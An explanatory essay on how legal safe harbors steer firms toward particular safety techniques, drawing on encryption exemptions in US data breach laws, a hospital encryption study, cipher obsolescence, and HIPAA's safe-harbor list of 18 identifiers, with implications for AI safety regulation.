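# Regulatory safe harbors and how they steer which AI safety techniques get adopted

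## What a safe harbor is and how it changes a firm's choice of safety measure

A regulatory safe harbor is a legal rule that lowers or removes a liability or duty for anyone who meets stated conditions. In many American states, for example, a company that loses customers' personal data must notify them unless the data was encrypted. This exemption makes encryption worth more to the company than other ways of protecting the same data, even though the law does not require it. A company with a limited security budget will take that extra value into account.

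Legislators in the United States and Europe have put safe harbors into laws and bills on artificial intelligence (AI). An AI developer can spend its safety budget on measures such as red-teaming (testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm), filters on a model's output, monitoring after release, and research into how a model works internally. Nobody can yet rank these with confidence. A legislature that makes one measure, document or procedure (the "recognized technique") the condition of a safe harbor may therefore choose the wrong one, and firms will still have a reason to follow it.

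To find a safe harbor, one has to look at what a provision does, because the label is a poor guide. *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors* (Davies, 2026) points out that Congress almost never uses the term. A search of section titles in the US Code finds only a handful of uses, while a search of the annotated code, which prints notes under each section, finds hundreds. Judges and officials attach the name later.

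### The legal forms

Most of the liability at stake is tort liability, the obligation to pay damages to people one has harmed. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. Under negligence, it pays only if it did not, and a judge or jury decides after the accident what reasonable care would have been. Separately, a firm can face fines and other penalties for breaking a statute.

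An exemption from a duty protects a firm most, because the firm then has no duty it could breach. Immunity leaves the duty in place but bars the claim. Few immunities are complete. Lemley (2007), in *Rationalizing Internet Safe Harbors*, described the American protections for internet companies as a patchwork: some barred damages but still let a court order the company to stop, some applied only if the company had a system for taking material down on notice, and a few types of claim had no safe harbor.

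Two weaker forms of safe harbor concern who must prove what. With an affirmative defense, the defendant must raise and prove the defense, which can defeat or reduce the claim even if the plaintiff's facts are true. A rebuttable presumption puts the burden on the plaintiff. For example, the court assumes that a developer used reasonable care until the plaintiff proves otherwise. That burden can be hard to meet for an injured person who can't see what happened inside the company.

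A cap limits the sum a court can award, and a reduced penalty lowers a fine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, uses "safe harbor" mainly to mean a reduced penalty. It models its provisions on regimes that offer reduced penalties or immunity to organizations that find their own violations through systematic auditing, disclose them promptly and correct them. These regimes exclude certain serious or bad-faith cases.

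Drafters can change the form of legal protection while keeping the same condition for receiving it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends a full safe harbor from tort claims over users' misuse of a model, but offers fallbacks. One would protect developers only for incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Another would replace the safe harbor with a rebuttable presumption against all tort claims. Unlike a liability cap, the threshold would leave a firm exposed to the largest losses. A legislature worried about AI catastrophes probably wants to preserve the incentive to prevent those losses.

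### Conditions that name a technique, a process or an outcome

The form of a safe harbor determines how much relief a firm gets, and its condition determines what the firm must do to get it. That condition can be a rule or a standard, a common distinction in legal theory. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when the law acquires its content. A rule's content is set before people act (drive no faster than 55 miles an hour), while a standard's is set afterwards, when a court applies it (drive at a reasonable speed). People can consult a rule in advance, so they are more likely to follow it, but a rule tends to catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate matter, since both rules and standards can be simple or elaborate.

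*Case Law, Systematic Law, and a Very Modest Suggestion* describes a safe harbor as a vague default standard combined with specified outcomes for particular sets of facts. For example, a standard like "take reasonable care" still applies to everyone, but a firm that adopts a listed safety measure doesn't have to worry about what "reasonable care" means.

The opposite device is a "sure shipwreck", which specifies conduct that is certain to break the law and leaves other conduct to be judged under the general standard. Morse (2016), in *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks*, argues that the two create different incentives. The title of a short notice of the article, *convergence versus bunching* (2015), summarizes the difference. Morse's example of a safe harbor is a government that tells lobbyists it will not question them if they spend up to $10 on food and drink for an official. Lobbyists then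 tend to spend exactly $10. A rule that only prohibited spending above some higher figure would restrain the big spenders without giving anyone a particular sum to aim at.

Safe harbor conditions differ in how much choice they leave the firm. The narrowest kind names a specific technique. American employers who check a new hire's right to work in the federal E-Verify database face no penalty if the worker later proves ineligible, and more than a million employers use it each year, according to the University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025), an account of Morse's research. Such a condition is easy to check, but firms that follow it also take on the technique's defects. A person whose name has changed or been misspelled may fail the E-Verify check despite having the right to work, and some employers turn such people away although the law lets them accept other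 proof.

A process condition requires the firm to carry out an assessment, keep a plan or follow a framework. The firm still chooses its technique, and may satisfy the condition with little more than good paperwork.

Outcome conditions leave the method entirely open, but they depend on how the outcome is measured. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that it would not flag their special-education policies in audits if special-education students made up no more than 8.5% of enrolment. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017, after a federal letter of reprimand. Before-and-after figures from one state cannot show how much of the fall the threshold caused, but a decline that ended 0.1 percentage points above the threshold is unlikely to be a coincidence. In college sports, federal officials offered to treat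 a program as nondiscriminatory if its ratio of female to male athletes was close to that of the student body, and some colleges met this condition partly by cutting men's wrestling and gymnastics.

The law did not forbid what lay outside the safe harbor in any of these cases. Districts could lawfully have exceeded 8.5%. Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, calls the result collateral harm and finds it especially likely where an intermediary, such as an employer or a school, applies the safe harbor to other people, because treating the boundary as a prohibition lets the intermediary monitor less and avoid risk. Something similar could happen to safety techniques. A safe harbor would not change the legal position of a developer with a better but unlisted method, but a cautious customer or board might still insist on the listed one.

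### A worked example

Suppose an accident causes $100 million in harm, and a firm that does nothing to prevent it has a 10% chance of causing one. Techniques A and B each cost $1 million. A cuts the chance to 5%, and B cuts it to 3%. The firm pays for all the harm it causes, as under strict liability, and picks the option with the lowest expected cost, which is the price of the technique plus the chance of an accident times the damages.

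| Firm's choice | Full liability | 80% relief for A only | 80% relief for A and B | Damages follow a tenth of harms | A tenth of harms, total immunity for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10m | $10m | $10m | $1m | $1m |
| Technique A | $6m | $2m | $2m | $1.5m | $1m |
| Technique B | $4m | $4m | $1.6m | $1.3m | $1.3m |

Under full liability the firm picks B, the safer technique. If a legislature then creates a safe harbor that removes 80% of liability for firms that use A, the cost of A drops to $2 million ($1 million for the technique and a fifth of the $5 million in expected damages), and the firm switches. Expected harm to the public rises from $3 million to $5 million, even though a count of compliant firms would show greater adoption of the recognized technique.

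A discount smaller than 80% can also make the firm switch to A. If d is the share of liability removed, A costs a total of 1 + 5(1 − d) million dollars and B costs 4 million, so the firm switches once d exceeds 40%. When the two techniques have the same price, this threshold depends only on the ratio of the remaining risks (1 − 3/5). If B is more expensive, a smaller discount is enough. At a price of $2 million for B, the firm would still choose it under full liability, for a total of $5 million against $6 million, but a discount of just over 20% would make it switch to A.

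Several of the legal forms can produce the same discount. A $20 million cap on damages for users of A removes 80% of the cost of this accident, and so does a rebuttable presumption that plaintiffs overcome one time in five. A presumption may look far milder than immunity and still provide a much larger discount than is needed to change the firm's choice.

If the 80% relief also covers B, then B costs the firm $1.6 million against $2 million for A, and the firm goes back to B, the better technique. A legislature might try to do this by protecting A "or any equally effective measure". Someone then has to decide whether B is equally effective. If a court does so after the accident, the firm is again subject to a standard and has lost the certainty that made the safe harbor attractive.

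The economic case for safe harbors rests on the value of legal certainty. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, model a firm that decides whether to go ahead with an activity, such as building a nuclear plant, and whether to take extra precautions. Some designs are safe and need none. Courts sometimes mistake a safe design for an unsafe one, so owners of safe designs face damages they should not owe, and some never build. Society loses when the unbuilt plant would have been worth more to the public than to its owner. A regulator who examines designs in advance can free the owners of safe designs from the risk of mistaken liability.

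Whether approval should end liability or only reduce it depends on whether the regulator ever approves unsafe designs. If it never does, approval should end liability. If it sometimes does, ending liability is still the best policy when an unsafe plant without precautions would do more good than harm. When such a plant would do more harm than good, Schwartzstein and Shleifer favor low damages, which deter some unsafe plants without keeping the safe ones from being built. They suggest that full protection might suit vaccines but would not suit airplanes.

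The argument applies only partly to the choice between A and B. In the model, a firm either takes the precaution or doesn't, so a worse precaution can't displace a better one. The regulator in the model also judges the risk of a particular design, which is harder than confirming that a firm has used a listed technique.

Court errors can push even a careful firm toward the weaker technique. Suppose the invented firm faces negligence instead of strict liability, and courts regard B as reasonable care and A as too little. If courts never erred, the firm would pay $1 million for B and no damages, and A with total immunity would at best cost the same. But if courts sometimes find the firm careless despite its use of B, A with total immunity is cheaper, however rare the errors. With 80% relief, A costs $2 million, and the firm prefers it once courts get more than a third of such cases wrong.

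### When the liability is weak

The example so far assumes that every harm leads to damages. Many do not, because victims cannot trace the cause, cannot prove it or never sue. If only a tenth of harms lead to damages, doing nothing costs the firm $1 million, A costs $1.5 million and B costs $1.3 million, so the firm does nothing. A safe harbor can save the firm no more than the damages it expects to pay, so even total immunity for A only lowers its cost to $1 million, the price of the technique itself. That only matches the cost of doing nothing.

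A firm too poor to pay for the harm it causes is in the same position. If it has $10 million and causes $100 million of harm, it can pay for only a tenth of it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Schwartzstein and Shleifer leave it out of their model but note that it applies particularly to small firms with limited resources.

A safe harbor for the inferior technique, A, reduces expected harm only when the share of harms that lead to damages falls within a narrow range. If the share is 12%, doing nothing costs the firm $1.2 million and B costs it $1.36 million, so without a safe harbor the firm takes no precaution. With immunity, A costs $1 million, so the firm adopts it and expected harm falls from $10 million to $5 million. Once the share passes about 14%, however, the firm would have chosen B without a safe harbor, and immunity for A increases expected harm. To tell which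 case applies to an industry, a legislature would need to know how often harm leads to damages, and for a new technology that is close to guesswork.

Relief from liability also protects the firm's insurer. An insurer that could tell the techniques apart would charge a firm using A more than a firm using B, because it would expect to pay $5 million for A and $3 million for B. Immunity for A removes that reason to charge more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI systems, favors statutes that assign liability more clearly, so long as they do not replace liability insurance with a "cruder proxy", such as blanket immunity in exchange for certification against a standard.

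### Work that is hard to measure, and lock-in

Safety work also usually has several parts, and a legislature can most easily name those that an outsider can verify. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) helps explain what can happen to the rest. It models an employee with several tasks, where the burden of the work depends on the total attention given to all of them. Higher pay for one task then draws attention away from the others. Critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores argue that teachers will drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, quality may suffer when factory workers are paid by the piece. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the competing activities become harder to measure, to the point where a fixed wage without incentive pay can be the best contract.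 They add that an employer can steer effort toward a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks.

A safe harbor can encourage the measure it lists while discouraging others. Suppose a firm already uses the listed measure and could spend another $0.5 million on monitoring, which no statute mentions and which would cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 3%. Under full liability, the monitoring saves the firm $2 million in expected damages, so the firm buys it. Inside a safe harbor that removes 80% of liability, the monitoring saves only $0.4 million, less than it costs, so the firm doesn't buy it. Ordinary liability attaches to the harm, so it rewards anything that prevents harm, including measures nobody has thought to list.

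The advantage holds only if courts can judge the safety work, and a negligence claim can also depend on what is visible. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) warns that, even under a negligence standard, the makers of language models might add more boilerplate warnings about relying on the system and neglect its accuracy or safety. A safe harbor that protected firms for giving such warnings would strengthen that incentive.

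Suppose the legislature named A before B existed, when A was the best technique available. B arrives five years later at the same price, but firms stay with A because they would lose their protection by switching. This is called lock-in, where firms keep using a technique because the law rewards it, even after better ones exist. Lock-in may also reinforce itself. When few firms buy a new technique, little evidence accumulates in its favor, and a legislature will want evidence before it amends the list.

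A safe harbor's conditions can become outdated, as they did in American copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects online services from some claims over what their users post. According to *Safe Harbors Under the Digital Milennium Copyright Act* (Scott, 2012), its drafters wanted certainty, so they built the safe harbors around the particular activities that had seemed troublesome in 1995. Those activities determined which services qualified and also served as a proxy for a service's willingness to cooperate with copyright owners. Online services later did things that nobody had been doing in 1995, but the proxy stayed in the statute.

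## Encryption exemptions in data breach laws

On April 5, 2002, a security breach at one of California's two general-purpose data centers exposed the state's payroll data. The state did not discover the breach until May 7 and did not tell its employees until May 21. *Are "Better" Security Breach Notification Laws Possible?* (Winn, 2009) traces the first American breach notification law, California's SB 1386, to this episode. From July 1, 2003, the law required state agencies and businesses that held Californians' personal information on computers to tell the people affected when an unauthorized person acquired it. By 2018 every state had a similar law.

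SB 1386 exempted encrypted data, which can be read only with the right key, through its definition of "personal information." The statute defines the term as a person's name together with, for example, a social security number, and only if the name or the number is unencrypted. A company that lost an encrypted customer file therefore had not lost personal information in the legal sense and did not have to notify anyone.

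Avoiding the duty to notify could save a firm a lot of money. The Investment Company Institute (2002), the trade association of American mutual funds, opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, estimating that one member firm would pay about $5 million per breach just for postage to its 15 million shareholders. The letter did not mention encryption, but it pointed out a cheaper way to avoid sending notices. A business had to report only the breaches it discovered, so it could avoid reporting by not looking for them. Winn adds that these laws committed no significant public money to catching firms that kept quiet, so many of those firms faced an expected penalty of zero. A firm that can safely ignore the duty to notify gains little from an exemption.

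Industry lobbied for the exemption when Congress took up data breach bills. In May 2005, *Storm Brews Over Encryption Safe Harbor in Data Breach Bills* (Carlson, 2005) reported that makers of security software and companies in several other industries wanted a federal law to override the state ones, and that most of them wanted it to exempt encrypted data. The software makers stood to benefit because the exemption would give every holder of customer data a reason to buy their products. A vice president of Entrust, one of these companies, argued that stolen encrypted data was gibberish to the thief. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer at the security firm Counterpane, objected that a company could encrypt its data with "a trivial algorithm" and get around the law. A policy analyst at Consumers Union preferred a law with the exemption to no law at all, but wanted the exemption kept narrow.

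### When the thief also has the key

Encryption lets an organization guard a small key instead of a large file. Burdon, Reid and Low explain in *Encryption Safe Harbours and Data Breach Notification Laws* why this is still hard. A 128-bit key can be up to 39 decimal digits long, which is too long to memorize, so the owner has to store it somewhere. If the owner leaves it unprotected on the same laptop as the file, the encryption adds very little protection. Many systems lock the key with a password, and then the data is only as safe as the password. In one test they cite, a guessing program recovered 67% of the passwords in a real database of 150. Best practice is to keep keys on a separate device, but this costs more and is less convenient.

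In August 2006 a thief stole a nurse's laptop that held the names, social security numbers and care details of 28,400 patients of Troy Beaumont Hospital in Detroit. The hospital had encrypted the data, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, use the case to show how carelessness can make encryption useless. A blanket exemption for encrypted data would still free the hospital from having to notify its patients.

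Some legislatures included a key-compromise clause, which withdraws the exemption if the thief also gets the key. New York's law, in force from December 2005, covers data that is "encrypted with an encryption key that has also been acquired". Miller and Tucker read each state's statute as it stood at the end of 2008 and counted ten states that withheld the exemption when the key was compromised, including New York, Massachusetts, Indiana and Oregon. Twenty-six states, including California, Texas, Florida and Illinois, had blanket exemptions. Hawaii, Idaho, Louisiana, Wyoming and the District of Columbia had notification laws that did not explicitly exempt encrypted data.

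California exempted all encrypted data from its breach notice requirement until January 1, 2017. *AB 1035* (2019), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the old rule as an incentive for companies to encrypt personal data so they could avoid giving notice. Since then, a company must also give notice when someone acquires encrypted data along with a key or security credential that could make it readable. The company itself decides whether that happened. It may be unable to tell if it doesn't fully understand the break-in, and it has a financial reason to conclude that the key is safe.

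A legislature can also replace the outright exemption with a weaker rule. Burdon and colleagues describe two such rules, a rebuttable presumption and a "factor-based" approach that treats encryption as one consideration in judging the risk. They prefer the factor-based approach, combined with two duties of notice. A company would report every breach to a regulator, but would notify the people affected only if there was a reasonable risk of harm. This means more work for companies and regulators than a blanket exemption, because someone has to examine how the company used encryption in each case.

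### Whether firms encrypted more

These laws changed security practices at some large organizations. *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw 2014) draws on interviews with nine chief information security officers in 2008 and 2009. Five of them said that breach notification laws played a substantial part in their security work, though the interviewers had not asked specifically about those laws. One large healthcare organization encrypted 40,000 laptops "in a very short period of time" because of the laws.

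Other security work suffered. One healthcare security chief had been adding staff and tools to counter increasingly sophisticated network attacks, until the breach laws "reversed the whole direction" and the money went to encryption. "If it moves, encrypt it," the officer said, adding that people gave little thought to whether anyone used the data. Several of the officers said their organizations were reacting to the laws and to well-publicized breaches, without any particular evidence that encrypting laptops would reduce identity theft. Thaw compares the result to locking the bank vault and leaving the back window open. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this diversion of effort.

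Survey evidence from the period on how widely organizations adopted encryption is mixed. Burdon and colleagues cite polls by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which 64% of American respondents in 2009 said their organization had adopted encryption to comply with privacy or data security rules, up from 51% in 2007. In Australia, which then had no breach notification law, only 15% gave a comparable answer. But fewer than 7% of the Americans invited to the 2009 survey returned a usable response, and people who care about encryption were probably more likely to reply. Winn cites a study in which, about six years after SB 1386 took effect, only 7% of 60 American companies had encrypted sensitive data from end to end and 47% had not finished encrypting their laptops.

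### The hospital study

Miller and Tucker had better data, because hospitals report in an annual survey which software they use. They combined this survey with a list of publicized breaches that volunteers at the Open Security Foundation had compiled from news reports and freedom-of-information requests. The combined data cover 4,325 hospitals in each year from 2005 to 2008, or 17,300 observations. In an average year, 1.9% of the hospitals had a publicized breach.

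Comparing hospitals with and without encryption would not settle whether encryption prevents breaches. A hospital with especially valuable records may be more likely both to buy encryption and to lose data. Miller and Tucker therefore looked for an "instrument", something that pushes hospitals toward encryption but has no other effect on breaches. They chose the blanket exemption, since some states had one and others did not. Their model, a bivariate probit, estimates two equations together:

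- chance of using encryption = Φ(a × exemption + other factors)
- chance of a publicized breach = Φ(b × encryption + other factors)

Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The exemption appears only in the first equation, and the model allows unobserved influences on the two outcomes to be correlated. The other factors include the hospital's size, pay, software and state, and the year.

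The share of hospitals using encryption changed as follows when states passed their breach laws.

| State breach law | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Covers hospitals, blanket exemption | 38% | 52% |
| Covers hospitals, no blanket exemption | 50% | 54% |
| Leaves hospitals out, blanket exemption | 47% | 54% |
| Leaves hospitals out, no blanket exemption | 50% | 58% |

In the full model, a blanket exemption raised the chance that a hospital used encryption by about 11 percentage points. As a check, the bottom half of the table covers cases where the breach law did not apply to hospitals. An exemption gave these hospitals no reason to encrypt, and encryption rose by similar amounts with and without one. Miller and Tucker also checked whether states with blanket exemptions simply had weaker laws. These states capped what a firm must spend on notification at an average of $232,000,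 against $211,000 elsewhere, so on this measure their laws were, if anything, slightly tougher.

Hospitals in the table's first row started well behind the rest and ended at about the same level, so some of their 14-point rise may be catching up that would have happened anyway. The check cannot rule this out, because the two groups of hospitals outside the law started only 3 points apart.

Many states without a blanket exemption still exempted encrypted data as long as the key was not compromised. The 11 points therefore measure how much more a blanket exemption encourages encryption than a conditional exemption or none. If the estimate is right, a state that adds a key-compromise clause may get better notice of breaches but less encryption.

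Encryption was linked to a higher yearly chance that a hospital would have a publicized breach. A simpler model, which does not use the exemption as an instrument, estimates a rise of 0.4 percentage points. The two-equation model estimates a rise of 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.9. The average yearly chance is 1.9% and about half of the observations involve encryption, so a 1.5-point rise implies a yearly risk of roughly 1.2% without encryption and 2.7% with it.

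The results by type of breach are less certain, because each type is rare. Fraud, which includes employees misusing patient records, rose significantly with encryption in the main model, but only about 64 of the 17,300 observations involve it. Lost equipment also rose with encryption in the simpler model, but that increase is not statistically significant in the main model. Theft shows no clear change in either model.

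Miller and Tucker suggest that employees take less care of a laptop when they believe its contents are safe, much as some drivers who wear seat belts take more risks. Managers may also relax their controls over who can open patient records, though encryption does not stop an employee who already has access. Miller and Tucker describe these explanations as speculative.

The study offers a separate explanation for why the estimate rises from 0.4 to 1.5 points. The larger figure reflects only hospitals that adopted encryption because of the law, and they may have installed it less thoroughly than hospitals that wanted to protect their data anyway. If so, a safe harbor would spread a poorer version of the recognized technique than voluntary adoption does. The study cannot test this directly because the survey asked only whether a hospital used encryption, not how much data it encrypted or whether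 the encryption protected stored files or communications.

There are also reasons to doubt the larger figure. In the two-equation model, the unobserved influences on encryption and those on breaches were not significantly correlated. If they are in fact uncorrelated, the simpler model is sound and its smaller estimate deserves at least as much weight. In an earlier version of the paper, Miller and Tucker used a linear model with the same instrument, and they acknowledged that its estimates were implausibly large.

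Uneven publicity could also bias the estimate. A hospital that loses encrypted data in a state with an exemption need not tell anyone, which should make publicized breaches rarer among hospitals that encrypt. Miller and Tucker found more of them, so this kind of underreporting cannot explain their result. To check whether breach laws made losses easier for the volunteers to find, they dropped 39 observations that came from official state databases, and the estimate fell only to 1.2 points.

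A count of breaches does not measure the harm each one does, which encryption may greatly reduce. A thief who steals a well-encrypted laptop without the key cannot read its data. If encryption raises the yearly risk of a breach from 1.2% to 2.7%, total harm still falls if encryption cuts the average harm per breach by more than about 57%. With the smaller estimate of 0.4 points, a cut of about 19% is enough. Encryption could easily achieve this for lost laptops, but it does not stop an employee with a valid password from reading the records. Miller and Tucker note that all nine breaches in their data whose news reports mentioned a consumer lawsuit happened at hospitals with encryption. Nine cases are too few to show that encrypted breaches are as harmful as others.

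### Breach laws and identity theft

Identity theft is closer to the harm that legislators wanted to prevent. A 2011 study of state breach laws by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti found that the laws reduced identity theft by about 6.1%, though a 2008 version had found almost no discernible effect. Both versions treat breach laws as a single policy, regardless of what each law exempts.

In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari estimates the effects of individual provisions separately, using about twenty years of identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission. His method, called synthetic control, compares each state that adopts a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose report rates followed a similar path before adoption. The estimated effect is the difference in report rates that emerges between the state and the mix after adoption.

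Basic notification requirements and a right for victims to sue each reduced reports by about 3–5%. Laws that required notice even for encrypted data reduced them by about 10%, as did laws that required firms to notify a state regulator. Reports rose by about 5% in states that made firms disclose even breaches they judged to be low-risk. These results fit Burdon and colleagues' recommendation that firms report every breach to the regulator but tell the public only about risky ones.

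Kesari's results suggest that blanket exemptions left some harmful breaches unreported, and he advises other states to close the loophole. But the number of reports to the commission depends on both how many victims there are and how willing they are to complain. The results also do not show what would happen if a state removed the exemption entirely, since a law can cover encrypted data when the key is lost and still exempt other encrypted data.

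Thaw's statistics bear on whether a safe harbor should be used without other security rules. Federal rules already required healthcare and financial companies to write and follow their own security plans, while most other companies faced only the state breach laws. Once companies were reporting breaches routinely, the number of reports fell up to four times faster at the other companies. Thaw infers that the healthcare and financial companies had less room to improve because they were already better protected, and concludes that security plans and breach laws work best together. The pattern could also appear if breach laws had more effect on companies that had faced no earlier rules. Thaw also found that the size of the difference depended on the dates chosen for the comparison.

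### What counts as encryption

SB 1386 did not define encryption, and neither did most of the laws modeled on it. As an example of the weak encryption this allowed, Thaw describes Microsoft Office 2003, which could encrypt documents with a cipher called RC4 and a 128-bit key. RC4 uses the key to generate a long stream of random-looking bits and combines them with the text. Office reused the same stream when a user edited a document and saved it again. Anyone with both versions could combine them to cancel out the stream, leaving the difference between the two texts and making both fairly easy to recover. Thaw thinks a lost laptop holding both versions of such a document would probably still have qualified for the exemption.

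Specifying a key length would not have fixed this. The Massachusetts statute defines encryption as using a "128-bit or higher algorithmic process", and the Office files would have met that threshold. The protection a key length gives also depends on the cipher. With a well-designed cipher for stored files, an attacker has to search through the possible keys, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. RSA, a widely used system of another type, relies on large numbers being hard to split into their prime factors, and an ordinary computer can factor a 128-bit number within seconds. In addition to the key length, the Massachusetts definition requires a low probability that anyone could read the data without the key, and the statute lets a state agency revise it.

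California took a different approach in 2015. Its definition of encrypted data covers data made unreadable to unauthorized people by a technology or method "generally accepted in the field of information security", without favoring a particular product or cipher (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2015). Connecticut went further by exempting data protected by encryption "or by any other method or technology" that makes it unreadable or unusable. This wording also rewards equally good alternatives to encryption, but it leaves more uncertainty about which methods qualify.

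US health rules are more specific. Since 2009, federal law has required healthcare providers and insurers to give notice when they lose "unsecured" patient information, and the Department of Health and Human Services has issued guidance on what makes information secure. Encrypted information qualifies only if there is a low probability that anyone could read it without the key and the key has not been compromised. The guidance tells organizations to keep the key on a different device or in a different place from the data. It also refers to technical publications from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, one for stored data and others for data in transit. Miller and Tucker's data end before these rules began.

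Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, a company must tell the regulator about a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high, but it is exempt from this second duty if it had applied measures that make the data "unintelligible to any person who is not authorised to access it". This condition is an outcome, and the regulation gives encryption as an example of how to meet it without naming a cipher.

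### When a cipher weakens

Ciphers weaken as attackers find flaws in them and computers get faster, but a law that exempts anything "encrypted" does not adjust. A company that keeps an old cipher also keeps its exemption, so replacing the cipher costs money without improving the company's legal position. This is a mild form of lock-in, because the company can still move to a better cipher without losing the exemption. It might lose the exemption if it moved to a different kind of safeguard.

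Key-compromise clauses do not solve this problem, because an attacker who breaks a cipher may not need the key. Someone who exploited the flaw in Office could read the documents without the key.

Under California's 2015 definition, a cipher stops qualifying for the exemption once specialists no longer accept it. Nobody announces when that happens, so a company may not know whether it is still protected until a court decides. The federal health guidance avoids much of this uncertainty by relying on NIST, which publishes schedules for retiring old methods. But references to standards also become outdated. The 2009 guidance names FIPS 140-2, a standard for testing encryption products that NIST replaced in 2019. Under the GDPR, the exemption does not cover data left readable by a broken cipher, and the company has to notice that the cipher is broken.

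Recent progress in factoring shows how quickly an encryption key's safety margin can shrink. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026 it rose twice in 16 days with the help of AI coding agents, first to 862 bits and then to 896. PostQuantum.com reported the results that month in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, said that many organizations with large fleets of data-center chips could now break 1,024-bit RSA keys.

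These records concern public-key encryption, which computers use mainly to exchange keys and verify identities. They do not weaken the ciphers that usually protect stored files, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), because the security of those ciphers does not depend on factoring. A laptop encrypted with AES is as safe as it was before September 2026. Some systems, however, encrypt a file with AES and then encrypt the AES key with RSA. If the RSA key is only 1,024 bits long, an attacker who factors it can decrypt the AES key and read the file.

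Whether the exemption covers such a system depends on the statute's wording. NIST stopped approving 1,024-bit RSA keys for federal use after 2013, so a law tied to its current standards would have withdrawn protection more than a decade before the new records. A law that requires only that data be "encrypted" would still protect the company. A key-compromise clause might apply, but a court would have to decide whether an attacker who calculates a key has "acquired" it.

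A thief can also copy encrypted records today and wait until someone breaks the cipher. American state laws generally tie the duty of notice to the original breach. If the encryption was sound then, the company did not have to give notice, and most of these statutes do not specify whether it must do so when the data becomes readable years later. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a company may have to give notice later if the key turns out to be compromised or someone finds a flaw in the encryption software.

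## The list of 18 identifiers in US health privacy law

American health privacy law also frees organizations from legal duties if they treat data in a particular way. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) restricts what healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors may do with patient information. The restrictions end once an organization has "de-identified" the information, meaning there is no reasonable basis to believe that anyone could use it to identify a patient. A hospital can then publish or sell the data without its patients' permission.

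The regulation, 45 CFR 164.514, offers two ways to de-identify health data. Under the safe harbor method, the organization removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers, social security numbers, medical record numbers and full-face photographs. It must cut dates down to the year and group all ages over 89 together. It may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. The last item on the list covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The organization must also have no "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify someone.

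The other route is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find that there is only a "very small" risk that a likely recipient could identify a patient, and must document the analysis. HHS, the federal health department, sets no numerical limit for this risk and doesn't require the expert to have a particular qualification. The expert can choose the technique, such as blurring ages or altering values slightly. In Kaplow's terms, the list is a rule and expert determination is a standard.

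### What the list leaves in a record

The list grew out of a demonstration by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. In 1997 she bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20 and compared it with insurance data on hospital patients. The insurance data had no names but gave each patient's birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code, which was enough for Sweeney to find the governor's medical records and mail them to him. In response, HHS first proposed removing all geography below the state level, then allowed three-digit ZIP codes after researchers objected (Krzyzanowski and Manson, 2022, *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor*).

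HHS took the 20,000-person threshold from simulations of how many people in an area have a unique combination of traits. It assumed that a released database would contain only about six demographic variables. The share of unique records depends heavily on the number of variables. In one simulation of a population of 25,000, 25% of the records were unique with nine variables, and 10% were unique when occupation was left out.

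An invented patient shows what the method does.

| Field | Original record | After removing the listed identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Ruth Calloway | Removed |
| Birth date | March 14, 1951 | 1951 |
| Sex | Female | Female |
| Address | 12 Mill Road, Bangor, Maine 04401 | Maine, 044 |
| Admission date | February 9, 2024 | 2024 |
| Record number | 5530192 | Removed |
| Diagnoses | Broken pelvis, diabetes, past alcohol dependence | Unchanged |
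| Doctor's note | "Retired harbor pilot, thrown from her horse at a winter fair" | Probably unchanged |

The catch-all might cover the doctor's note, but only if "retired harbor pilot" counts as a unique characteristic. HHS gives a much clearer example, a patient whose listed occupation is "current President of State University". If a local newspaper reported the accident with Calloway's name, age and home town, a reader could search the released data for a woman born in 1951 with a broken pelvis. If only one record matched, the reader would also learn about her diabetes and alcohol dependence.

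### Attacks on data that did not meet the list

Many of the best-known re-identifications are weak evidence about how well the list protects patients, because the data would not have met its requirements. The governor's record, for example, included his full birth date and ZIP code. He was also unusually easy to identify because his hospital stay was public knowledge. Krzyzanowski and Manson recount a later critique pointing out that the voter list omitted about 35,000 adults in Cambridge. Any of them might have shared an ordinary patient's details, so matching that patient to the voter list would not have been conclusive.

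*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 published attacks, six of them on health data. The attackers identified an average of 26% of the records across all the attacks and 34% in those on health data. These averages are very uncertain, partly because many of the databases were small. Only two attacks were on data de-identified to an existing standard, and only one of those involved health data.

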